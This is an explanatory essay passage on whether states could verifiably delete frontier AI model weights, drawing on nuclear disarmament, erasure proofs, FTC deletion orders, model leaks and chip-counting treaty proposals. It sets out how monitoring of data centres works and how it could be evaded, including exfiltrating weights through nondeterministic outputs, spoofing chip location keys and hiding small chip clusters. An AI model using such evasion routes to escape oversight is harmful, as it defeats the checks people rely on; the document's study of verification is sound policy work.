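Would-be bomb makers also need tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and that documents do not fully convey. South Africa's work on the more compact bomb shows the difficulty. Its engineers had studied the American literature and knew they had to set off an explosive at many points at once to squeeze the core evenly. In 1990 they tried a small test with an aluminium ball in place of the uranium. Dents in the ball would have shown how even the blast was, but the explosion started a brush fire, everyone fled, and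 nobody ever found the ball. Kelley thought the engineers were capable but that this part of the program had barely started.

### Could nuclear weapons be "uninvented"?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, challenged the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. American weapon designers told them that they could not tell from computer programs alone whether a new design would work. The designers relied on judgement, which newcomers acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing the results of nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that such skill disappears if nobody passes it on, so if all design work stopped for a generation, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old documents.

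They also argued that if a written recipe were enough, later countries should have built the bomb much faster than the United States, which took about three years. The Soviet Union took four, although its spies had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Britain took more than five after deciding to build one in 1947, although some of its scientists had worked on the American project.

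The dates do not settle this, because each country also had to build reactors and plants to make its own fissile material, and that construction could account for much of the delay. A better test of the design problem alone is an American experiment of 1964 to 1967, in which the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a paper design that the laboratory thought credible, but they never had to cast the metal or get the explosives to fire together.

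South Africa's experience suggests that hands-on skill matters less for a crude bomb than for a dependable weapon. By 1977, three years after the government authorised the work, AEC scientists had assembled a complete device with depleted uranium in place of HEU. Armscor did not finish a weapon that an aircraft could deliver until 1988. It would therefore be risky to rely on lost skills to stop a state or terrorist group from building the simplest kind of bomb if it had stolen enough HEU.

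The best evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's view came later, from the United States. In the 2000s the government wanted to refurbish old warheads and found that it could no longer make one of their materials, code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the makers had kept few records in the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew the process had left. Los Alamos later discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original workers had not known, and so could not have documented.

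Even so, the United States did recover the process, after some years and considerable expense. MacKenzie and Spinardi had called nuclear weapons uninvented only in a qualified sense, and reinventors would start out knowing that a bomb is possible. Losing the skill makes rebuilding slower and less certain, which is a real benefit of disarmament, but it does not make rebuilding impossible.

### What stands between a model file and its use

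Nobody could have built a weapon from the Tinners' gigabyte of files without uranium, an enrichment plant and people who could machine metal and shape explosives. A frontier AI model may take up two terabytes, about two thousand times as much, but someone who copies it has the finished product. The numbers in the file already reflect the skill that went into training it, including much that the engineers could not have explained in writing. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a working warhead with no lock, which its owner could duplicate almost for free.

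Running a model takes some skill. A large one has to be split across dozens of chips, and the operator needs a description of how the weights fit together and the code that turns text into numbers. But these are small files that a developer would normally keep with the weights. Free software already does the splitting for open-weight models, and many companies and universities use it. A competent team could probably get an ordinary model working in days or weeks, though an unusual design might take longer. Getting good results on difficult tasks also takes practice, but users can gain that by using the model, whereas bomb makers cannot practise on a real bomb without using up fissile material.

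Tacit knowledge matters far more in training the next model than in running an existing one. If a state kept its weights but lost its researchers, its model would slowly fall behind its rivals' models. That is a significant loss, but the old model would still do everything it did before. Unlike Ukraine's ageing warheads, weights do not wear out as long as someone keeps a good copy.

The forgotten folders in the Swiss archive could not have given anyone a bomb on their own. Inspectors in Libya could tolerate some doubt about stray copies, but the same doubt about a model's weights would matter much more, because the main physical obstacle for anyone with a copy would be getting enough chips to run it. A state would therefore need some way to prove that it had deleted every copy.

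## Can a state prove that it has deleted every copy of a model?

A state could delete its most capable AI model in an afternoon, but it would have much more trouble convincing another government that no copy was left, because the file is small and easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Developers often shrink each weight to one byte to save memory, which halves the file and usually lowers quality slightly.

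Copying the file takes little time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a link of 100 gigabits per second as typical at the edge of a data centre. Such a link could carry a terabyte in 80 seconds. A fast home connection of one gigabit per second would need a little over two hours.

A developer also routinely makes many copies. At one byte per weight, the model fills the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips, so a company that served it from 100,000 of these chips would be running more than 7,600 copies at once. It would also have backups, versions saved during training in case the run failed, and versions adjusted for particular customers. Even an honest company might struggle to list them all. Switzerland wanted to destroy the Tinner files and still overlooked 39 folders of copies in its own archive.

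### What an inspector can learn from the state

Suppose a state tells an inspector that it has deleted every copy. Either this is true, or one more copy exists somewhere that the inspector has not seen. The argument that she can't tell which has four steps:

1. A copy of a file is identical to the original, and making it takes nothing away from the original.
2. A state that has kept a copy can therefore show the inspector everything that a state without one could show, including the same empty drives, the same logs and the same signed statements.
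3. If the inspector would see the same things in both cases, seeing them does not tell her which case she is in.
4. Any evidence that no copy exists has to come from something the state does not control.

Probability gives the same result. The rule for updating a belief on new evidence is:

odds of a hidden copy after the visit = odds before the visit × P(evidence if there is a copy) / P(evidence if there is none)

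If the state can produce the evidence equally well whether or not it has kept a copy, the two probabilities are the same and the fraction equals one. An inspector who put the chance of a hidden copy at 30 percent before her visit should still put it at 30 percent afterwards, however many drives she has watched the state wipe.

In practice the fraction may be less than one, because liars make mistakes. South Africa's records were valuable partly for this reason. To hide a bomb's worth of HEU, the Atomic Energy Corporation would have had to forge years of plant records so that they agreed with each other and with the uranium. A state that keeps a copy of a model has almost nothing to forge, because its records of training, using and deleting the model can all be genuine. Its only false statement is that there are no other copies.

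A material balance like the one at Pelindaba would not help either, because records of chips and electricity might show that a state trained a model but not how many times someone copied it. Iraq also had to prove a negative before the 2003 invasion, and failed, but inspectors could at least estimate how much anthrax it might have made.

The argument rules out proof from the state alone, but other evidence might still make an outsider reasonably confident. Two cryptographic techniques look at first like exceptions to the argument.

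### Proving that one machine is empty

In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik proposed a way for a device to prove that it has erased its memory. The method was meant for cheap devices, such as industrial sensors, that might contain malicious software. The verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold. The device writes them over everything it had stored and then sends them back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns all of it must have stored all of it, leaving no room for anything else. A small program in read-only memory, which malicious software cannot change, receives and returns the data.

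The proof holds even against a cheat with unlimited computing power, but only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has, nobody has altered the hardware, and the device gets no outside help while the test runs. With outside help, the device could have another machine answer for it and erase nothing.

Sending so much data is slow. A 20-terabyte hard drive that writes 250 megabytes per second would need about 22 hours to take in the random data and as long again to return it, although a data centre could test many drives at once. *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011) describes a way to send much less, using calculations that have a short description but need a large amount of memory. The verifier sends a brief instruction, and the device can answer correctly only by using the memory that the verifier wants cleared.

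A later paper, *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024), relaxes the rule against outside help. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of the stored data and times each reply. A helper further away than the device could not reply fast enough, so the device has to hold the data itself. The paper proves that its methods erase all but a small proportion of the memory, whereas the proof for one earlier method covered only 1/32 of it.

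Their mathematical model puts no limit on the distant helper's memory. This is the right assumption for their purpose, since they only want to know whether the device in front of them is clean. But it means the proof still holds if the helper has a perfect copy of everything the device has just erased.

Once somebody had adapted these methods to large computers, an inspector could use them on every declared server in a country. If the state did not want its drives back, she could simply watch a crew shred them. Either way, she would know that those machines no longer held the weights, but not whether an undeclared machine did. A country that cleared 99.9 percent of its drives could still have the whole model if one copy survived on the rest.

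A state might instead offer to keep its model and remove only the dangerous parts, such as detailed knowledge of pathogens. Removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model is called machine unlearning. The most thorough method is to train the model again without the data, but this is expensive, so most methods adjust the existing weights to get a similar result. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to check the result, describes how a developer can show convincingly that the data's influence has gone as an unresolved question. It cites work in which a model passed one test of forgetting and failed another, so a developer could publish only the test that its model passed. Even a perfect test would apply only to the model given to the inspector, and the state would still have to prove that it had deleted the original.

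### Certified deletion with quantum states

The other technique proves that somebody has given up information, not only that a machine is empty. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) consider a sender, Alice, who gives Bob an encrypted message and later wants proof that he has deleted it. They call this "clearly" impossible with ordinary data, since Bob can keep a copy of the encrypted message and wait for the key. They contrast this with a locked safe. If Bob returns the safe unopened, Alice knows that he can never read what is inside, even if he later finds the key.

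Someone holding quantum data can prove they have deleted it, because the laws of physics do not in general allow anyone to copy quantum states. Alice writes random bits into quantum particles, choosing one of two methods for each bit and keeping her choices secret. Measuring a particle by the method she used gives the right bit, while measuring it by the other method gives a random result and destroys the bit. She uses the bits she wrote by one method to scramble her message, and the rest as checks.

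To delete the message, Bob measures every particle by the method that suits the check bits and sends Alice the results. She tests whether the check bits are right. Bob does not know which particles hold them, so he cannot measure only those and save the rest. Measuring every particle destroys the bits he would need to unscramble the message.

The proof relies on a form of the uncertainty principle. For n particles, Bob's uncertainty about the message bits and his uncertainty about the check bits must add up to at least n bits. If he can give Alice an almost perfect set of check bits, his uncertainty about them is close to zero, so his uncertainty about the message must be close to n bits, even if he gets the key afterwards. The scheme needs only simple quantum equipment, and Bob's certificate is an ordinary string of numbers.

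None of this helps a state that has trained its own model. The comparison with the safe works only if Bob has never had the safe and the key at the same time, and a developer has had both from the start. Training produces the weights as ordinary numbers on ordinary chips. If the developer then wrote them into quantum particles and certified that it had deleted the particles, the certificate would not cover the original numbers.

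Scale is another obstacle. The original scheme needs at least one particle for each bit of the message, so a one-terabyte model would need more than eight trillion. Laboratories have held only thousands at a time. A developer could encrypt the weights conventionally and put only the short key into particles, but it would have had the unencrypted weights beforehand and could have kept a copy.

Certified deletion might someday help a country that borrows another country's model. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) discusses attempts to combine it with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. In principle, the borrower could then run the model without ever seeing the weights, and later prove that it had deleted its encrypted copy. But homomorphic encryption is still far too slow for frontier models, and the owner would keep the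 weights anyway.

### When a regulator orders a company to delete a model

Authorities have ordered companies to destroy AI models, though none of these was a frontier model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did so in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete any algorithms derived wholly or partly from that data. According to *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the FTC reasons that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or anything it built with that data.

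Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, announced in January 2021, gave the company 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. This wording would be useful in a treaty because it covers adjusted versions as well as exact copies. To demonstrate compliance, the company had to confirm the deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury.

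The company, by then renamed Paravision, filed a compliance report the following year. The entry on deletion is a single sentence, in which Paravision says it submitted the required statements on time. The FTC made the report public at the request of the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group. Otherwise, according to the group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*, people would have had to file a freedom of information request to read it.

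The report shows only that Paravision swore it had destroyed its algorithms, although Mintz takes it as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. Paravision's statement is probably true. The FTC could demand records within ten days, interview any staff who agreed, and send investigators posing as customers, and the order was to last 20 years. Paravision also had little reason to cheat, since it had closed the Ever app in September 2020 and said that none of the technology it sold had been trained on users' photos.

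The order made an exception for material that a court or another law required Everalbum to preserve, if the company told the FTC what it was keeping and confirmed the deletion when the obligation ended. The Swiss authorities had to make a similar exception for evidence in the Tinner prosecutions. A treaty that required a state to delete its models would probably need one too, since inspectors might want a copy to establish what the state had built.

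The FTC used the remedy several more times over the next few years. CyberScoop reported that the agency required Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, to delete algorithms derived from videos Ring had unlawfully reviewed. In December 2023 the FTC told the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to destroy models derived from its face recognition system, which had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. That complaint was about how Rite Aid had used the system. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a study of the remedy, notes that the remedy's scope has widened in this way and that other enforcers have begun to invoke it.

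More recently the FTC seems less inclined to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given about three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require any deletion, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later it told the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with third parties, as PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reported. An outsider would have had great difficulty checking what had happened to the files between 2014 and 2026.

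In all these cases the authorities relied mainly on the company's word and could punish it for lying. That is reasonable when the model is an outdated face recognition system and the company's managers could go to prison for perjury. A government that lied about a frontier model would gain much more, and no court could jail it. Other governments could threaten sanctions, but could impose them for the lie only if they found a remaining copy.

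### Leaks

Deletion also fails if someone outside the state's control already has the weights. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion weights and took up about 130 gigabytes. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not recall the files people had already downloaded.

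In January 2024, a model that seemed to come from the French AI company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies where a file came from, so it can help a company trace a leak, but only after someone finds the copy.

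In both cases the weights leaked through people the developer trusted. Neither model was the best of its day, and public leaks are weak evidence about the theft of better ones, because a thief who wanted to use a stronger model would have no reason to post it. A state could in good faith delete a model that a rival's spies or a careless contractor had already copied. It would have kept its promise, but it could not show that the capability was gone, and if the copy was public, the state could download the model again.

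### Custody from the moment of training

Nuclear inspectors do not have proof either. The IAEA offers "credible assurances", which other governments accept because several kinds of evidence agree. The same approach might work for AI if outsiders controlled the weights from the moment they were created.

Under this arrangement, inspectors would be at the data centre before training began. They would check the machines, control what entered and left the building, and limit or record the traffic on its connections. The weights and every backup and intermediate version would be created inside that perimeter and stay there. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this a promising way to keep track of every running copy of a model, with strong security keeping the weights inside a data centre that inspectors watch closely. The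 recording device that Cankaya and colleagues propose could be part of the perimeter, although they do not address undeclared computers.

When inspectors have had custody of a building since before the model existed, they have to establish only that no copy has left, instead of searching a whole country for a file. If none has, the state's declaration would be complete. Secure erasure would also be much more useful, because wiping or shredding every drive and chip in the building would delete every copy.

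Monitoring a model from the start of its training seems to be the best answer to the argument that deletion cannot be proved, because the evidence comes from seals, recordings and inspectors that the state does not control. But it cannot help with models that already exist, which developers trained without foreign inspectors present and have run in many data centres, sometimes in several countries. If a government wanted to give up those models, others would have only its word and whatever evidence they could collect.

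A gap in custody would also do lasting damage to inspectors' confidence. If a seal on a uranium store breaks, inspectors can weigh the uranium again to find out whether any is missing. But copying a model leaves its weights unchanged, so if the monitoring of a data centre failed for an hour, inspectors could not tell from the file whether someone had copied it. They could restore their confidence only by having the state delete the model and train another under supervision.

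The technology is not ready either. Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced state will try to cheat, and they warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to stop it. They say that work on protecting weights from theft, and on data centres that rival governments would both trust, needs to start years in advance. They add that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so on-site inspectors could do some of this sooner.

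The greater difficulty may be getting a state to consent, because it would have to accept foreign inspectors during the training of a valuable model, years before it intended to give the model up. South Africa let inspectors see its weapons program only after ending it. A firm would also have to keep its model in a few supervised buildings instead of running it wherever its customers were. Two rival states might accept these rules if both had to follow them, but a state would be unlikely to accept them alone.

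### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Where custody is impossible, outsiders can still look for people who know about a copy. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, and note that they have strong precedents. The IAEA learned about Libya's pre-1995 dealings with the Khan network from members of the network. Witnesses provide better evidence than wiped drives because a state can show wiped drives whether or not it has kept a copy, while a witness is more likely to report a hidden copy if there is one.

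Silence from potential witnesses is then some evidence that no copy remains, and it is stronger evidence if more people would know about a copy. The inspector in this example starts with a 30 percent suspicion that a copy is hidden. If a hidden copy would lead someone to come forward within five years 60 percent of the time, five years of silence should reduce her suspicion to about 15 percent. If intelligence agencies would independently find half of such copies and have found none, it falls to about 8 percent. But if only a few trusted people knew about the copy, and there was a 10 percent chance that one of them would talk, silence alone would reduce her suspicion only to about 28 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

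The small numbers are more realistic for AI. Training a frontier model takes a large team, but keeping a copy afterwards does not. A hidden enrichment plant, by contrast, needs operators and maintenance crews for as long as it runs. Members of the Khan network had helped supply Libya's industrial nuclear program, yet their evidence correcting Libya's account took more than three years to emerge.

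Intelligence agencies are also better at finding equipment than information, and a model file on a drive would be at least as hard to find as the bomb drawings they missed in Libya. They would have a better chance if the state tried to use the copy, because the state would need chips to run it.

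## Could inspectors count chips instead of copies?

A hidden copy of a model does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips, and chips are objects that inspectors can count. Several researchers have therefore proposed that an AI agreement should treat advanced chips roughly as the IAEA treats uranium. Inspectors would find the chips, check what they were being used for, and try to make sure that no state secretly had a large number, rather than search for every copy of the weights.

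### How far chips resemble uranium

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives two reasons why nuclear inspectors concentrate on material. Getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is much harder than designing and assembling a bomb. Both metals are fairly rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Chips are a similar bottleneck for AI, since training a frontier model takes thousands of them and fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But chips give off no radiation, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a stolen AI chip would be hard to tell from any other computer from a distance.

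Chips are easier to count than uranium is to measure. The inspectors at Pelindaba struggled with a margin of error of hundreds of kilograms of U-235, but chips come in whole numbers and can carry individual identifiers, so if someone removes 1,000 from a declared data centre, the next count will be 1,000 short. Establishing the starting inventory is harder. Millions of AI chips already exist, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of them, only public estimates that were often very uncertain.

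Baker found no known major failure in the stronger IAEA safeguards that followed the discoveries in Iraq. Few states have seriously tried to cheat them, so this is only modest evidence that they work. The older system failed to find undeclared sites, which suggests that anyone designing chip inspections should plan for hidden chips from the start.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty centred on chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions. States could keep running their existing models, so this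 is not a rollback treaty, but any rollback that relied on inspecting chips would need similar rules.

The draft measures training in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures the size of a training run. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip that works three times as fast as an H100 counts as three. The main rules are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
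- Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and monitoring while it runs.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one network must keep them in a declared site that inspectors monitor.

The training limit of 10^24 FLOP is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much computation to train. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than the limit.

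The limit of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 does about 990 trillion useful operations a second during training, so sixteen do about 1.6 × 10^16. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could do a little training, but a banned run would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rule by accident.

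States would have 120 days to declare every larger group of chips and bring it under monitoring. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. The deadline looks optimistic even by the drafters' own estimates. They expect to register data centres with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those with 1,000 by day 10 and those with 100 by day 100, but groups of around 16 only in the second year.

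### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to locate chips. The simpler one is a register in which each state reports who owns AI chips and where they are. Inspectors visit the sites and check a random sample against the list. Cameras and guarded gates show whether anyone moves chips between visits.

The other way is for chips to report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. But a state that extracted the key could put it in another device, which would answer from the declared building while the real chip worked elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a well-resourced government.

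Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared chips. Sales records from manufacturers and distributors would show who had bought chips, and interviews with technicians might reveal where they went. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that satellites can see. Aluminium smelters need similar lines, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a secret data centre.

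These methods work much better on large sites. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart were more cautious, suggesting that a search might work if only data centres with more than 50,000 chips mattered. They preferred to track each chip from the factory, partly because several small sites may one day be able to train a large model together.

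### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still not know what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres record every job they run, and that inspectors check that the unexplained hours of chip time are too few for a banned job.

Operators would have to account for nearly all of their chips' time. On the draft treaty's assumptions, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million H100-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator could explain 95 percent of them, the remaining 360,000 would still be enough for a banned training run.

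The operator could also lie about what a job was. To test this, inspectors would pick recorded jobs at random, repeat them on other computers and compare the results. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 4 percent of the records were false, 80 checks would have about a 96 percent chance of catching the operator. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give the same chance if only 0.1 percent were false. The number of checks does not depend on how many jobs the data centre ran, so the method could work for very large sites.

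It is hard to choose where to repeat the jobs, because the computers there would need the operator's code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be among a government's most sensitive secrets. Both sides would have to trust that nothing would leak from the building. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, a shorter version of the draft treaty's rules on chip use, would have an international agency repeat the jobs in its own facility. No such agency exists, and a government might well refuse to send its weights to one.

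Scher and Thiergart also propose a check that does not require access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A model's text answers are small enough to pass through a slow connection. Training across several groups would take too long, because the groups would have to exchange updates to the weights constantly. Cameras and ordinary network equipment could enforce the limit on connection speed, though this limit would also slow permitted work with images or video.

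This check is seriously limited for rollback because it can show that chips are not training a large model, but not whether they are running a permitted model or one the state has promised to delete. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to rerun some of the work on the declared model and check whether the answers match.

### Recording what goes in and out

In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a way to collect evidence for such checks. A device on every connection between the data centre and the outside would compute a digital fingerprint of all data passing through. The inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, and the operator would store the data. Later the inspectors could pick a fingerprint and ask for the data behind it, and a separate secure facility would use that data to repeat the computation. As with the copied hard drives in Iraq, altered data would not match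 the fingerprint.

Both sides need to trust the device. The design uses glass splitters that send part of the light in a fibre to each party, so the operator can confirm that the inspectors get only fingerprints. The design also closes some hidden channels. An operator could smuggle out a message in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their labels, so the device sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the labels with random numbers that both parties help to generate.

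The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Repeating a computation on AI chips can give slightly different results, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could use these to hide information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could escape with each token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. Their example is a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second:

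200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the operator controls all the answers. Making computations exactly repeatable would close most of the gap. Recent work suggests this is possible at scale, but nobody has yet built the device.

### Six layers of evidence

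Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, do not expect any one method to be enough. They describe six largely independent layers of compliance checks, so that a state would have to defeat all six to cheat safely. They consider only AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records of what each chip has done | The chip's supplier might have tampered with it, and some old chips might need replacing |
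| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange, to compare with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of total computing, to compare with the declared total | Needs trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
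| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other governments may find it hard to check |

The verification layers are less independent for hidden chips than for declared ones. A power meter or network tap provides no information about a building where it isn't installed. The three layers that rely on people could still reveal such a building, but a small, loyal team would weaken all three at once. However, a site with thousands of chips would need many more people than a hidden file does.

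### What sixteen chips could do

Suppose a state claims to have deleted a one-terabyte model but has kept a copy. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory (80 each), enough to hold the weights and leave 280 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. The draft treaty would let the state keep these chips outside monitored sites. They would draw about 11 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply.

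Sixteen chips could serve only a limited number of users. They would produce 32,000 tokens a second at the rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume for a large cluster. A small group of chips with little spare memory would probably do much worse, so the table below uses a range from a tenth of that rate to the full rate. It also assumes that each task needs 50 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read. Its estimates of how hard the chips would be to find come from Scher and colleagues.

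| H100s | Copies of the model | Power for the chips | Tasks at once | Time to train with 10^24 FLOP | Finding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 11 kW | 64–640 | 2 years | Hard |
| 1,000 | 62 | 0.7 MW | 4,000–40,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 625 | 7 MW | 40,000–400,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 70 MW | 400,000–4 million | 3 hours | Easy |

Inspectors could therefore limit how much a state used a forbidden model, but could not stop it from having one. How much that limit would help depends on what the state wants the model for. A small team looking for a flaw in an important piece of software, or for advice on making a pathogen, might need only one good answer, which a single copy could produce. A state that wanted to use AI throughout its economy, or to process most of another country's intercepted messages, would need tens of thousands of chips or more,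 and inspectors would have a good chance of finding them.

Scientific research falls between these cases. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A thousand hidden chips could run a similar number of tasks at once. A running task is not the same as a researcher, and AI research also uses chips for experiments, but if the model were good enough, a hidden site of this size could matter strategically. Scher and colleagues also become unsure at this size whether anyone would find the site. For a highly capable model, inspectors would probably need to reliably detect hidden groups of around 1,000 chips, and nobody has shown that they can.

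The draft's limit also works better for training a model than for running one. Training requires chips to work closely together, while separate copies of a finished model do not need to communicate. A state could put 16 chips in each of 60 offices and have nearly 1,000. The draft forbids splitting up chips to avoid monitoring, but inspectors would have to notice the pattern in sales records or hear about it from someone.

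The H100-equivalent has a similar flaw, because it measures speed but not memory. Nvidia's later H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them would hold two copies of the model and still count as sixteen H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues accept this flaw because speed matters more in training. A rollback agreement would need to limit memory too.

### Could other states control the supply?

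Counting chips is much less useful if a state can easily get more in secret. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in June 2025, argues that AI has no excludable input, meaning none that some countries can keep from others as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but the commentary cites reports that smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China. It also predicts that Chinese companies will catch up with the few firms that now dominate the supply chain, and that better methods will reduce the need for the best chips.

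Scher and Thiergart call chips excludable but say the kinds useful for AI could change. The argument rests on how few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print their finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy any.

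Smuggling is the strongest part of the objection. Scher and colleagues themselves think it likely that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s to China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 6,250 copies of the one-terabyte model. Many of these chips are probably in commercial data centres that the Chinese government could find. But if it wanted to cheat, they would be a good source for a secret site, because the manufacturers' sales records would not show where they were.

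South Africa's highly enriched uranium from the 1980s is still usable in a bomb, but owners typically replace AI chips within a few years, partly because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. A hidden stock of smuggled chips would therefore lose value if inspectors could prevent new chips from being added.

The contrast with nuclear material is also weaker than AI Frontiers suggests. Many countries have natural uranium. Other governments tried to control the equipment to enrich it, but Khan's network sold that equipment to Libya for years. Nuclear controls worked partly because they made a bomb slow and expensive to build, which gave other governments time to notice. Chip controls could do the same without being perfect.

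AI Frontiers also argues that if free open-weight models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have less reason to buy large numbers of the best chips. That would weaken controls on the most advanced chips, but open-weight models still need chips to run. Unlike deleting a state's own weights, limiting its total chips would restrict its use of open-weight models as much as its use of secret ones.

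The concentrated supply chain would help inspectors most in the many countries that import nearly all their AI chips. Other governments could limit what these countries bought and would know roughly how many chips they had. It would help less in China, which, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, has an emerging supply chain of its own. China could make chips that appear in no foreign sales records, so inspectors would need access to its chip plants.

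### What could start now

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that within a year governments could set up a chip register, inspect and count chips, and use satellites to look for data centres. They thought joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a site could be ready in less than two years. These methods need political agreement and trained staff more than new technology. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programs and interviews also need relatively little preparation.

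The technical methods need more time. Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips that report their own location would take two to four years. A secure processor that sits beside an existing chip and checks its work might take one or two years to develop, and about another year to manufacture and install. Building equivalent security into the chips would take perhaps three to five years. A year later, Scher and colleagues still expected the most secure versions of this technology to take two to five years, because they knew of no significant progress. Baker and colleagues think that states could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers solve several open problems. They want companies to start pilot projects and invite experts to try to break them.

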